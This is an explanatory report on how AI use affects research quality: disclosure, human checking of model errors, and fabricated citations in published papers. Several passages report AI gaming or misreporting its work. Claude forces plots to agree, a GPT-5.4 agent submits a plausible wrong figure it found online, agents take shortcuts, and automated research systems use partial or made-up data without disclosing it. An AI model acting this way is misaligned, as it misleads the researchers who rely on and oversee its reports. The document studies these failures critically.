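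Detection software gives some idea of how common AI-written text has become. Wang and colleagues' experiment included a control group whose earlier writing had shown little sign of AI. Over the year after the feedback went out, the software attributed an average of 14.2% of the text in that group's abstracts to language models. The estimate is noisy, and such software may misjudge the style of people writing in a second language. It also can't detect that a model chose the studies or suggested the argument if a person wrote the sentences. Counting disclosure statements and comparing them with detected text would therefore miss the uses most likely to affect a conclusion.

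Readers can judge the influence only if a statement covers all four routes and lists the models, their versions and the dates.

| Route | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Studies shown first | Which searches the model ran, which studies came only from it, and how else the authors searched |
| Framing | Whether the authors wrote down their own interpretation first, and what changed afterwards |
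| Suggested sentences | Which passages the model drafted or reworded, especially the abstract and conclusions |
| Missing objections | Who or what looked for counter-arguments, and which ones the authors added |

Bhat and colleagues report that they used ChatGPT alongside Google Scholar to find literature for two sections, that they used ChatGPT and Claude to refine their text, and that they wrote and finalised everything themselves. This is more than many readers would expect, but it omits the model versions and which papers ChatGPT found. Their assurance that people finalised the text is also weaker than it sounds, because participants in their own study felt in control for much the same reason.

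The statement in Bronder's *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) goes much further and names each model and its role. ChatGPT Sol 5.6 acted as "research architect" and drafted and revised the paper, while Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 reviewed it. Bronder chose the research questions, made the final decisions about design and interpretation, and accepts responsibility. Readers still can't tell whether he had reached his interpretation before he read the model's draft, or what he changed in it.

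Researchers who write down their conclusion before consulting a model can compare the final version with it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* recommends that researchers form their own interpretation first, and Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before using a model. This doesn't guarantee protection. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study had already written their own paragraph and still approved an AI version that made them seem more extreme.

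Unless authors work under supervision, nobody else can confirm that they formed their interpretation before consulting a model. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* suggests that reviewers check instead whether authors can defend their interpretation without AI. This would expose authors who don't understand their own paper, but it would not reveal where the interpretation came from, because someone who has adopted a model's framing and worked with it for months may defend it very well. A dated note of the authors' original view, shared with the paper, would be better evidence, although they could still have consulted a model before writing it.

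## Do researchers catch the model's errors?

Researchers catch some of a model's errors, but nobody seems to have measured how many they miss when they check an AI-written literature review. In the closest experiments, research teams that used ChatGPT found fewer major coding errors than teams without it, but law students with an AI assistant that quoted its evidence made fewer mistakes than students without one. Checking seems to work best when a person can quickly compare each answer with its source, which is much harder with a summary of disputed studies than with a single fact.

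### Why people miss errors in fluent text

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, point out that it does the most damage when people accept a wrong answer to a question they would have got right alone. To measure this, experimenters need to give the same questions to people with and without the machine, because people who accept its errors might have made the same mistakes by themselves.

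Readers often treat the quality of the writing as a rough guide to the quality of the work. A careless student's summary tends to have vague sentences and muddled references, which prompt a supervisor to look more closely. A language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones, so the supervisor doesn't get this warning. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) argue in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* that the fluency and confident structure that make an assistant pleasant to use also make people feel less need to check it.

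Asking the model how sure it is may not help researchers catch its errors. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested five coding agents running on OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The agents had to rerun the code behind published papers and report a result. They succeeded 93% of the time, but their stated confidence averaged only 32.1% and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. Confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but that number had no relation to whether the final answer was right. A researcher who checked only the low-confidence answers would have caught about as many errors by checking the same number of answers at random.

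A model's explanation can make people more likely to accept its errors. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, and others in which explanations that pointed to checkable evidence made them rely less. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time they needed by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

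Checking also uses up the time the model was supposed to save. Someone who reads all 80 papers to check a summary of them has saved very little time. If most of the summary is right, most checks will find no errors, which makes it tempting to stop checking.

### How many errors a check leaves behind

Suppose a model extracts 400 effect sizes for a meta-analysis and gets 5% of them wrong, so the table contains 20 errors. The number left after a check is

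errors left = N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of values, e is the error rate and c is the share of errors the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 60% leaves 8 errors, and one who catches 10% leaves 18.

Neither reviewer can tell from the corrections alone how good the check was, because a short list can mean either that the table was accurate or that the reviewer wasn't paying attention. The careful reviewer finds 12 errors, while the careless one finds 2 and may conclude that the model was right 99.5% of the time.

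The direction of the remaining errors matters as much as their number. Suppose each error reverses the sign of an effect of 0.4, changing the value by 0.8. When the researcher averages the 400 values, the errors mostly cancel if their directions are random, but add up if they all turn negative results into positive ones.

| Errors left | Typical change in the average, random directions | Change in the average, all upwards |
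|---|---|---|
| 20 (no check) | 0.009 | 0.040 |
| 18 (reviewer catches 10%) | 0.008 | 0.036 |
| 8 (reviewer catches 60%) | 0.006 | 0.016 |

The largest of these changes is as big as the corrected average of 0.04 that Maier and colleagues found for nudging. Collecting more studies wouldn't remove the change from one-sided errors. With 4,000 values and the same careless reviewer, it would still be 0.036, while the change from random errors would shrink to about 0.003.

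Checking can itself make the errors one-sided. Suppose 10 of the 20 errors push the average up and 10 push it down, so that they cancel exactly. A reviewer who expects a positive effect checks the surprising negative values closely and catches 8 of the 10 errors there, but catches only 2 of the 10 that fit the expectation. The table now has half as many errors, but 8 of the remaining 10 push the average up, so it is too high by 0.012. The average was more accurate before the check, even though more of the individual values were wrong.

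### How much checking people say they would do

In a study published in September 2026, Islam and colleagues asked people about their trust in unchecked AI output. They built CoSLR, a system of AI agents that helps with systematic reviews. It runs on third-party language models and requires the user to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report.

In October and November 2025, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried the system. Each spent about 15 minutes on a simplified review. They defined a topic, generated a search, chose and uploaded papers, asked the system questions about them and had it write a report. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted its summaries and reports without human checking.

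Of the 63 participants, 22 (34.9%) rated their trust in the system at 4 or 5, another 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2. High trust was somewhat less common among the 40 who identified as researchers (30.0%) than among the other 23 (43.5%), but a gap this size could easily be chance in such a small sample. People who trusted the system more also expected it to save them more time, although nobody had completed a full review with it.

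Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third of the participants would let unverified synthesis stand. The worry is reasonable, but the researchers planted no errors and relied on self-reports, so they didn't observe anyone doing this. Someone who gives a trust rating of 4 after a short demonstration might still check every line before publishing under their own name, while a close deadline might lead someone who gave a 2 to approve a report without reading it.

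A record of human approval means little in this system because a user can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation, without opening any of the sources. Islam and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance. Users rated those interfaces as less useful than quicker ones, so a company that designs its tool around user satisfaction may remove the features that help people catch errors.

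### Looking for errors with and without ChatGPT

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment, in which 288 researchers worked in 103 randomly assigned teams at seven one-day events between February and November 2024. Human-only teams worked without AI, AI-assisted teams used ChatGPT as an assistant, and AI-led teams had ChatGPT do the work with as little human guidance as possible.

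Each team had seven hours with a published social science paper, its data and its code. It had to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors, and propose and run up to two robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under other reasonable choices. Every event included two studies with coding errors that the organisers had already found but not made public. These errors included badly merged datasets, wrongly defined variables and code that didn't do what the paper described.

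The teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, the AI-assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%. If each condition had about 34 teams, the first two rates differ by one team. But the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors than the AI-assisted teams. The AI-led teams found fewer errors of every kind, proposed weaker robustness checks and took longer. In an earlier version of the abstract, the difference between AI-assisted and AI-led teams was 0.4 major errors per team.

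It isn't clear why having ChatGPT made teams worse at finding major errors. They may have asked it about the code instead of reading the code closely, or lost time writing prompts and following up its wrong suggestions. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI-led teams had particular trouble with conceptually flawed code that handled the data incorrectly. Such code can run without an error message and produce a normal-looking table, so finding the mistake requires thinking about what the code should do.

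The experiment shows that adding an AI assistant to a careful search for errors can make the search less effective. It doesn't directly measure how well people catch a model's mistakes, because the errors were in code that researchers had published. All participants were offered co-authorship regardless of how well they did, which may have reduced their effort, though this applied to every group.

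The models have improved a great deal since 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37% as a lower bound on what AI can do. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 completed all 39 reproduction tasks in Nadgir and colleagues' updated benchmark. The papers in that benchmark were already known to be reproducible, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but 37% is clearly out of date. The finding about major errors may still hold, because rerunning code correctly is a different skill from noticing that the code is wrong.

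### Faster, but no answer key

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small trial with people, which provides newer evidence on reproduction but little on catching errors. Five evaluators tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science, with two or three evaluators per paper. They worked manually in half of the 50 sessions and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4, in the other half.

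The manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as the assisted ones. This probably understates the time saved, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. After a person started it, the agent completed 19 of its 25 sessions without further help. In one of the other six, it made a major error that a person had to correct.

An evaluator noticed this one major error, but the trial had no independently verified answers, so we can't tell how many errors the evaluators missed. All five evaluators also co-wrote the paper. They had experience with this kind of work and knew what the study was about, so a typical researcher might get a different speedup and check less carefully.

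An example from the benchmark, which had an answer key, shows what a missed error could look like. GPT-5.4, running in a different scaffold, had to rerun a program and report a measure of its accuracy. The links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. The agent searched the web for the paper's published results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a figure from the wrong experimental condition. Someone without the answer key might have missed the error, because the number was plausible, of the right kind, and from the right paper.

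How an agent got past a problem was a better warning sign than its stated confidence. Agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they diagnosed the cause of a failure and made a targeted fix to the original code, but only 67.8% of the time when they abandoned the code and wrote their own version. Because both approaches produce a number, a researcher can tell which one the agent used only by checking the record of its work.

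Even the people who build tests miss errors. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 faulty tasks in the original 45-task benchmark, including some with wrong answers in the key, and 20 tasks that agents could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the result from a file that already contained it. They discovered many of these problems only after agents became good enough to expose them.

### What human approval adds

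*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, June 2026) tested whether requiring human approval makes AI-run research more reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out social science projects from the research question to a draft paper, using four large datasets. In the unsupervised version, the model wrote the code for preparing and analysing the data. In the supervised version, fixed code did that work, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish.

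Of the 100 unsupervised runs, 72 had at least one critical failure, compared with 16 of the 100 supervised ones. The most common failures in the unsupervised runs were invented references or other fabrications (21 runs), conclusions that didn't match the results (18) and questions the data couldn't answer (17). The gap was widest for a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where 88% of unsupervised runs and 16% of supervised runs failed.

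The comparison changed both the code and the human role at once, so Zhu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to separate the two effects. It used two of the datasets, with 20 runs in each condition.

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 failed | 7 of 20 failed |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 failed | 14 of 20 failed |

Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with human approval and 21 of 40 without it. If approval made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 11% of the time. Fewer runs failed with approval, as expected, but there were too few runs to show how much the human contributed.

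The definition of failure also makes human approval look more effective. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if a person found a serious flaw and refused to approve the paper, because the system had stopped an unreliable claim. This makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers out of journals. But a person who refused every paper would have a failure rate of zero, just as a screener that rejects every abstract can look very accurate.

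This rule affects the main results. Experts judged that the method could credibly support a causal claim in 65 of the 100 supervised runs, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. So at least 19 runs with a weak method didn't count as failures, presumably because someone had stopped them. Counting every weak method as a failure would raise the supervised failure rate to at least 35%, still about half the unsupervised rate. The experts weren't told which version had produced each run, but they could sometimes have guessed, because only a supervised run could end with a documented refusal.

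In one project, the system proposed to measure the effect of a rural health insurance scheme in China on inflammation by comparing rural people with urban ones. The comparison is valid only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a statistical test in the fixed code showed that they were not. The model's early drafts understated the problem and suggested that a smaller sample might repair it. After several rounds of review, the problem became a reason not to publish, and the human refused approval.

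Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long the gatekeepers spent on each decision, what they looked at or whether another person would have decided differently. So the experiment supports putting a person at these points, but it doesn't show how carefully that person has to check.

### When an AI assistant made reviewers more accurate

Worledge and colleagues' study of default judgments is the best evidence that people can work well with a fallible assistant. A court may issue a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. In the debt cases they studied, the reviewer must confirm from the company's documents that it met the legal requirements, such as suing within four years of the last payment.

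In one experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training, and some were randomly given an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each student reviewed 12 real cases from Los Angeles, with up to 10 minutes per case. For each requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and quoted the passages that supported it. Students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster than students without it. The table shows the accuracy on each requirement.

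| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
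| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant for the first three requirements. The time savings were significant for all requirements except the ownership record and the proof of agreement.

The assistant alone beat the unassisted students on every requirement, so much of the improvement could have come from following good advice. But the students caught most of its mistakes, and on six of the seven requirements they did slightly better with the assistant than it did alone, although this advantage was not statistically significant. In a few cases, assisted students accepted a wrong recommendation on something that unassisted students got right. With a less accurate assistant, the same habits could have done more harm than good.

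People reviewing without AI don't set a very high standard either. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. The court had rejected none of the six. Its staff had about four minutes per case, less than half the time the students had.

Several features of the task and the tool made checking easier:

- Each case had only about 55 pages, and the evidence had to be somewhere in them.
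- The students answered narrow questions, such as whether the complaint gave the date of the last payment, instead of approving a whole report.
- The model had to extract its quotations before writing an answer. Software then looked for each one in the case file and discarded any it couldn't find, so an invented quotation could not reach the student.
- The student could open the original page and see the passage highlighted.

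The assistant helped students most when they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a particular fact. Confirming a date on a highlighted page takes seconds, rather than the minutes needed to find it in 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for other tasks where checking an answer is faster than producing one.

The results were less impressive where a reviewer had to reason from several documents, as with the record of who had owned the debt. Six cases had a defective record, and the students caught three with the assistant and three without it. Six cases are too few to say much, but the result makes sense, because a quotation lets someone confirm what a document contains but doesn't help them notice that a document is missing.

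Checking a sample size in an extraction table is like answering the easier court questions. Judging a synthesis of disputed studies is harder because no single passage can confirm the overall conclusion. Accurate quotations could even make a one-sided answer look more trustworthy.

### A supervisor and an auditor

Two researchers' experiences show different ways of checking an AI-produced paper. In the first, Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor, supervised Claude as it wrote a paper in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published his account, *Vibe physics* (2026), on its website.

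After three days, he had a professional-looking paper. Then he found two serious problems:

- When its plots didn't match, Claude had been adjusting parameters until they did, instead of looking for the cause.
- An error at the very beginning of the calculation undermined all the results that followed.

After about a week of work, Schwartz had a paper that appeared to be correct. He concluded that language models can't yet do original theoretical physics on their own but can greatly speed up the work of experts who watch them carefully.

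An ordinary check could miss both errors. Physicists compare plots because agreement between two calculations suggests that both are right, but the comparison is useless if the model has forced them to agree. An error in the first step is also hard to detect from later steps, which can all be consistent with it. Schwartz found the problems because he knew the subject well enough to question a result that looked finished, and even he found them only after he had a polished draft. A researcher using a model to enter an unfamiliar field would be much less able to catch such errors.

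The automated system that Kubota and colleagues built to replicate published analyses could run into the same problem. It writes code from a paper's description, runs it, and has a language model score how closely the output matches the published table. It then revises the code until the score is high enough or it runs out of attempts. If the published table is wrong, code that reproduces the mistake will score well. Kubota and colleagues keep reports of the discrepancies along the way, and a reviewer may learn more from these than from the final match.

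Andrew Hall, a political scientist, had AI produce an extension of a study on voting by mail, and an independent auditor checked the result. An outside auditor has no draft to defend and hasn't spent days getting used to how the model frames the problem. Hall's subject is also easier to audit than Schwartz's. Research on voting by mail relies heavily on election results and on when each place changed its rules, and an auditor can compare both with official records. For a new calculation in theoretical physics, there may be no record to compare it with.

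How much an auditor can find also depends on what they receive. In *The more you automate, the less you see* (2026), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah gave two automated research systems a task with a known answer. Both systems often used only part of a dataset or made up data without disclosing this in their final reports. Luo and colleagues argue that such flaws are mostly invisible in the finished manuscript and that auditors need the full record of the system's steps. An auditor who received only Schwartz's draft from the third day would have seen a professional-looking paper with plots that matched.

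## What happens to an error once it is published?

Most invented references in published papers seem to stay there. Two audits from 2026 found that such references have increased sharply since mid-2024, though their totals differ widely and neither can show that AI produced any particular reference. Moderators and peer reviewers remove only a minority of invented references. In two disputes over US health policy, outsiders exposed false citations within weeks, but the exposure did not lead officials to withdraw the claims.

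### An AI researcher's own invented reference

Maxim Topaz, an associate professor at Columbia University's School of Nursing who leads a team developing AI for healthcare, routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of his papers. A few weeks after he submitted one, the journal asked about a reference. Topaz told Fortune (2026) that the tool had added the reference without notice and that the source did not exist. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the reference got past several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

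Topaz, who had studied AI for 15 years, concluded that if a model could slip an invented reference into his writing, it could happen to anyone. He told CBS News that invented references typically appear when an author states a fact and asks a model for a citation. He had only wanted help with polishing, so he had no particular reason to expect a new source. An author who checks every reference before having a model tidy the text can still submit an invented one.

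### How Topaz's team looked for others

This experience led Topaz to look for the same problem in other people's papers. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter in *The Lancet*, reports an audit of 2.47 million papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research.

The team's software extracted 125.6 million references and kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the main index of biomedical papers. It compared each reference with the record its identifier pointed to. Filters removed mismatches caused by formatting, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, set aside loosely abbreviated titles of real works. The software then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It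 classified a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of the four, and as an ordinary error if the work was real but the identifier was wrong.

This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the software's precision, the share of flagged references that were fabricated, at 91%. About 360 of the 4,046 may therefore be false alarms. The team did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed.

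The audit reports two rates that are easy to confuse. One is the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference, and the other is the share of all references that are fabricated.

| Period | Papers affected | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

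In early 2026, about 36 in every 10,000 papers (one in 277) contained fabricated references. Those 36 papers had about 57 fabricated references in total, or 1.6 each, compared with about 1.1 each in 2023. Most of the increase in fabricated references therefore came from more papers being affected, rather than more per affected paper.

Some papers were much worse than average. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated, and all of them closely fitted the paper's narrow surgical topic, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

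The fabrication rate was also 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. If this is a rate per paper, reviews' longer reference lists may explain part of the difference. The higher rate matters either way, because clinical guidelines often rely on reviews, and researchers use them to find sources in unfamiliar fields.

### Why another audit found far more

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) audited 111 million references and estimated that 146,932 false ones appeared in 2025. The references came from papers on PubMed Central and three preprint servers, where researchers share papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

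Their software searched for each title in several databases, ending with Google Scholar. Some titles never matched anything, but this also happened before ChatGPT existed, because databases lack some real works and software misreads some titles. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the increase over the earlier rate:

estimated false references = N × (u − u₀)

Here N is the number of references, u is the share that match nothing now, and u₀ is the share that matched nothing before language models were widely used. Suppose the share rises from 1.00% to 1.27%. Out of 10,000 references, 127 now match nothing, and about 27 of those are probably invented, though the method can't identify which ones.

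By August 2025, the increase was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues' data end that month, so the annual total of 146,932 assumes that the trend continued until December and is less exact than it looks.

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.47 million from PubMed Central | 2.52 million from three preprint servers and a 10% sample of PubMed Central |
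| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | January 2020 to August 2025 |
| References checked | 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier | 111 million, with or without one |
| What counts as false | A reference found in none of four databases | The rise in unmatched titles above the earlier rate |
| Result | 4,046 over the whole period | 146,932 in 2025 |

Differences in coverage explain only part of the gap. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 false references in August 2025. That one-month total is about twice what Topaz and colleagues found in the archive's open-access papers over more than three years.

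The references that Topaz and colleagues excluded probably matter more. These were the 23% without a PubMed identifier, which the researchers describe as mostly websites, books and reports. But an invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could include it only if the reference gave a wrong one. The software therefore probably excluded many invented references at the start.

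The detection rules also produce different errors. Topaz and colleagues used several filters to avoid flagging real references as fabricated, and these tend to let some fabricated references through. Zhao and colleagues' estimate would be too high if something other than fabrication had increased the share of unmatched references, for example if authors had begun to cite more works that databases cover poorly. But they consider it a lower bound because they checked only titles and were lenient about spelling and formatting.

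A third study, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Software flagged 2,950 papers with a suspicious reference, but a check by hand found that only 295 of them cited something that didn't exist. A researcher who treated every failed search as a fabrication would have been wrong about nine in ten of the flagged papers. This method also found a steep increase, from 20 confirmed papers in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

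The 4,046 references are therefore mostly specific cases that anyone can look up, but they are probably a small part of the problem. The larger estimate is a better guide to the problem's size, as long as its baseline is sound. At Topaz and colleagues' rate for early 2026, someone reading 80 recent biomedical papers has about a 25% chance of finding at least one that contains a fabricated reference. At Zhao and colleagues' rate for August 2025, the 80 papers would contain about 11 fabricated references on average, probably concentrated in a few papers.

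### Is AI the cause?

AI is probably the main cause of the increase, but the evidence is indirect. As Practical Neurology notes, Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause. They mention careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers) as possible causes. They found one pattern that looked like a paper mill, in which two authors appeared on 11 papers in the same surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total.

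Both audits found that the steep rise began in mid-2024, about a year later than publication delays would explain. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Topaz and colleagues point out that papers typically take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, which would delay any effect only until mid-2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later rise may reflect newer tools that search the web and add citations automatically. That is a guess, and a slightly surprising one, because models with search invent fewer references than models without it, though heavier use could outweigh the lower error rate.

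Zhao and colleagues also have some evidence, which Topaz and colleagues lack, linking false references to AI use. They used signs of AI in the wording of abstracts to estimate how much each field on arXiv relied on language models. Fields with more AI-assisted writing tended to have more false references, with a correlation of 0.44. Differences in AI use therefore account for about 19% of the variation between fields, and other causes may explain much of the rest. Individual papers with stronger signs of AI writing also had more false references.

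The false references were spread thinly over many papers, and most of the increase came from papers in which no more than 10% of the references were unmatched. This pattern is more consistent with authors accepting a few of a model's suggestions unchecked than with a small number of entirely fake papers. The problem was worse among small teams and less experienced authors. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers.

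Even a clearly nonexistent reference doesn't prove that the author who cited it used AI. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may copy references from Google Scholar or reference software, where the false entry may already exist. A model could have generated the false reference even if the author who cited it never used one.

Zhao and colleagues also found that when a false reference carried the name of a real scholar, that scholar had on average published 69% more papers than scholars named in comparable real references. Readers may trust a claim more when a well-known name is attached to it. The real references in the affected papers also leaned towards prominent authors. If models suggested many of those too, they may be directing attention away from lesser-known critics even when the references they suggest are real.

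### What moderation and peer review remove

A preprint server's moderators are the first people who could stop a false reference. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were false, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they presumably rejected these papers for other faults. An estimated 78.8% of the false references were in manuscripts that the moderators accepted.

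Peer review removed even fewer false references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and 85.3% of the references counted as false were still there. The true share of false references that survived may be somewhat lower, because some unmatched references are real works missing from the databases, and nobody had a reason to remove those.

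If both rates applied to the same papers, of 1,000 false references, 788 would remain after moderation and 672 after peer review. This is only a rough illustration, because the rates come from different servers. It also leaves out papers that journals rejected.

Choosing prestigious journals offers only limited protection against false references. The top tenth of the biomedical journals by scientific impact had noticeably fewer of them, and the bottom tenth had more. For the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear relation to impact.

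Published errors are rarely corrected. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. Many publishers may not have known about the references, so this figure does not show how they react once someone tells them. Topaz told ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking, but that action is very rare. He and his colleagues want publishers to screen published papers as well as new submissions.

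### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who don't check a language model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, explained the rule in a statement that FlowingData (2026) reprinted. Authors are responsible for everything in a paper they sign, however they produced it, and the ban applies if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a model wrote.

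The preprint server arXiv can ban authors when a paper contains evidence that they didn't check a language model's output. That evidence can include invented references, a leftover prompt or a comment from the AI system, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. After the ban, another outlet has to accept an author's papers before arXiv will host them. Dietterich argues that if authors didn't check the model's output, readers can't trust anything else in the paper.

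That presumption is reasonable, but it isn't always right. Topaz's draft contained an invented reference, but that doesn't mean his research was unsound. Before arXiv's announcement, Sakai and colleagues argued that a nonexistent reference alone should not lead to an immediate penalty, because the author may have copied it from another source. They would rather give authors tools to check their references before submission. Under arXiv's rule, much depends on what moderators treat as incontrovertible evidence. Unlike a leftover prompt, a single false reference doesn't directly show that the author used a model.

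Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate that 3,353 false references appeared on arXiv in August 2025. The threat of a ban may make authors more careful even if moderators catch few offenders, but the audits' data end too early to show whether it has. The ban gives authors little reason to check whether a real source supports their claim, because an unsupported citation is rarely incontrovertible evidence against them.

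### How a false reference spreads

Researchers often take references from earlier papers, so one invented reference can turn up in several papers whose authors never used AI. A simple model shows what determines how far it goes. Let R be the average number of later papers that copy the reference from each paper containing it. If R is below 1, the expected number of papers with the reference, including the first, is

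total = 1 / (1 − R)

Suppose 50 papers cite the first one, and 1% of them copy the false reference from it. R is then 0.5, and the reference ends up in two papers on average. If 90 papers cite it, R is 0.9 and the average is ten. At 100 papers or more, R is at least 1 and the expected total has no limit. These totals hold only if each later paper is as influential as the first, which is unrealistic, and neither audit measured R. But the calculation shows why an error in a widely read review is worse than the same error in a paper few people cite.

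Copying also makes a false reference harder to detect. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so someone who searches for an invented title may find an entry and assume the work exists. Zhao and colleagues found that entries for nonexistent works have increased steeply since 2024.

The audits could miss a false reference that has spread widely enough. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title, and Topaz and colleagues also searched Google Scholar before calling a reference fabricated. A researcher who wants to be sure has to find the work itself, not just an entry for it.

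A claim can also become false as it passes from one writer to another. This happened in news coverage of the *Lancet* audit. A CBS News article begins by reporting that more than 4,000 papers contained references to nonexistent research, but the audit found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers. The article later gives the number of papers correctly, as nearly 3,000. It also reports that none of the errors had been corrected, although publishers had responded to 1.6% of the papers. A model or a hurried researcher could repeat either mistake and cite a real article for it.

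Zhao and colleagues think unsupported citations are more common than invented references and harder to detect, but they didn't count them in their audit.

Future models may also learn today's false references. Zhao and colleagues raise this concern because developers often train models on the same open-access papers. They did not test it, and the paper they cite for it is about training models on text generated by other models, not about references. The effect may be limited, since models memorize rarely cited papers poorly and would presumably memorize a rarely cited false one poorly too. A false reference that many papers had copied would be easier to learn. A model with search could also repeat a false reference without any new training, by finding it in a published paper.

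### The MAHA report

In May 2025, the US government's Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, led by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. It covered several disputed questions, including the effects of advertising on unnecessary prescriptions and of screens on children's sleep. The administration called it a "clear, evidence-based foundation" for action, according to The New York Times' *White House Health Report Included Fake Citations* (2025).

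About a week later, two reporters at the news outlet NOTUS showed that seven of the studies cited in the MAHA report did not exist. WORLD's *MAHA report cites nonexistent sources, news outlet says* describes three of them. The MAHA report attributed one, on adolescent anxiety, to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who had worked on the topic but had not written the paper. It cited the other two to support the claim that more drug advertising to the public had led to more prescriptions of antidepressants and ADHD drugs for children.

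The report also misdescribed real studies. According to Fortune (2025), Mariana Figueiro told NOTUS that the report used her study as evidence about children's sleep, although its participants were college students, and named the wrong journal. Another researcher said that her team's review, which the report cited, compared antidepressants with each other and with placebo and did not cover psychotherapy.

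There is good evidence that someone used AI for at least some of the references. According to eWeek's *Alleged AI Controversy*, *The Washington Post* found "oaicite", a marker that OpenAI's models use for citations, in some of the report's web addresses. This doesn't show that a model wrote the report or invented those seven studies. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, declined to comment on whether AI was used.

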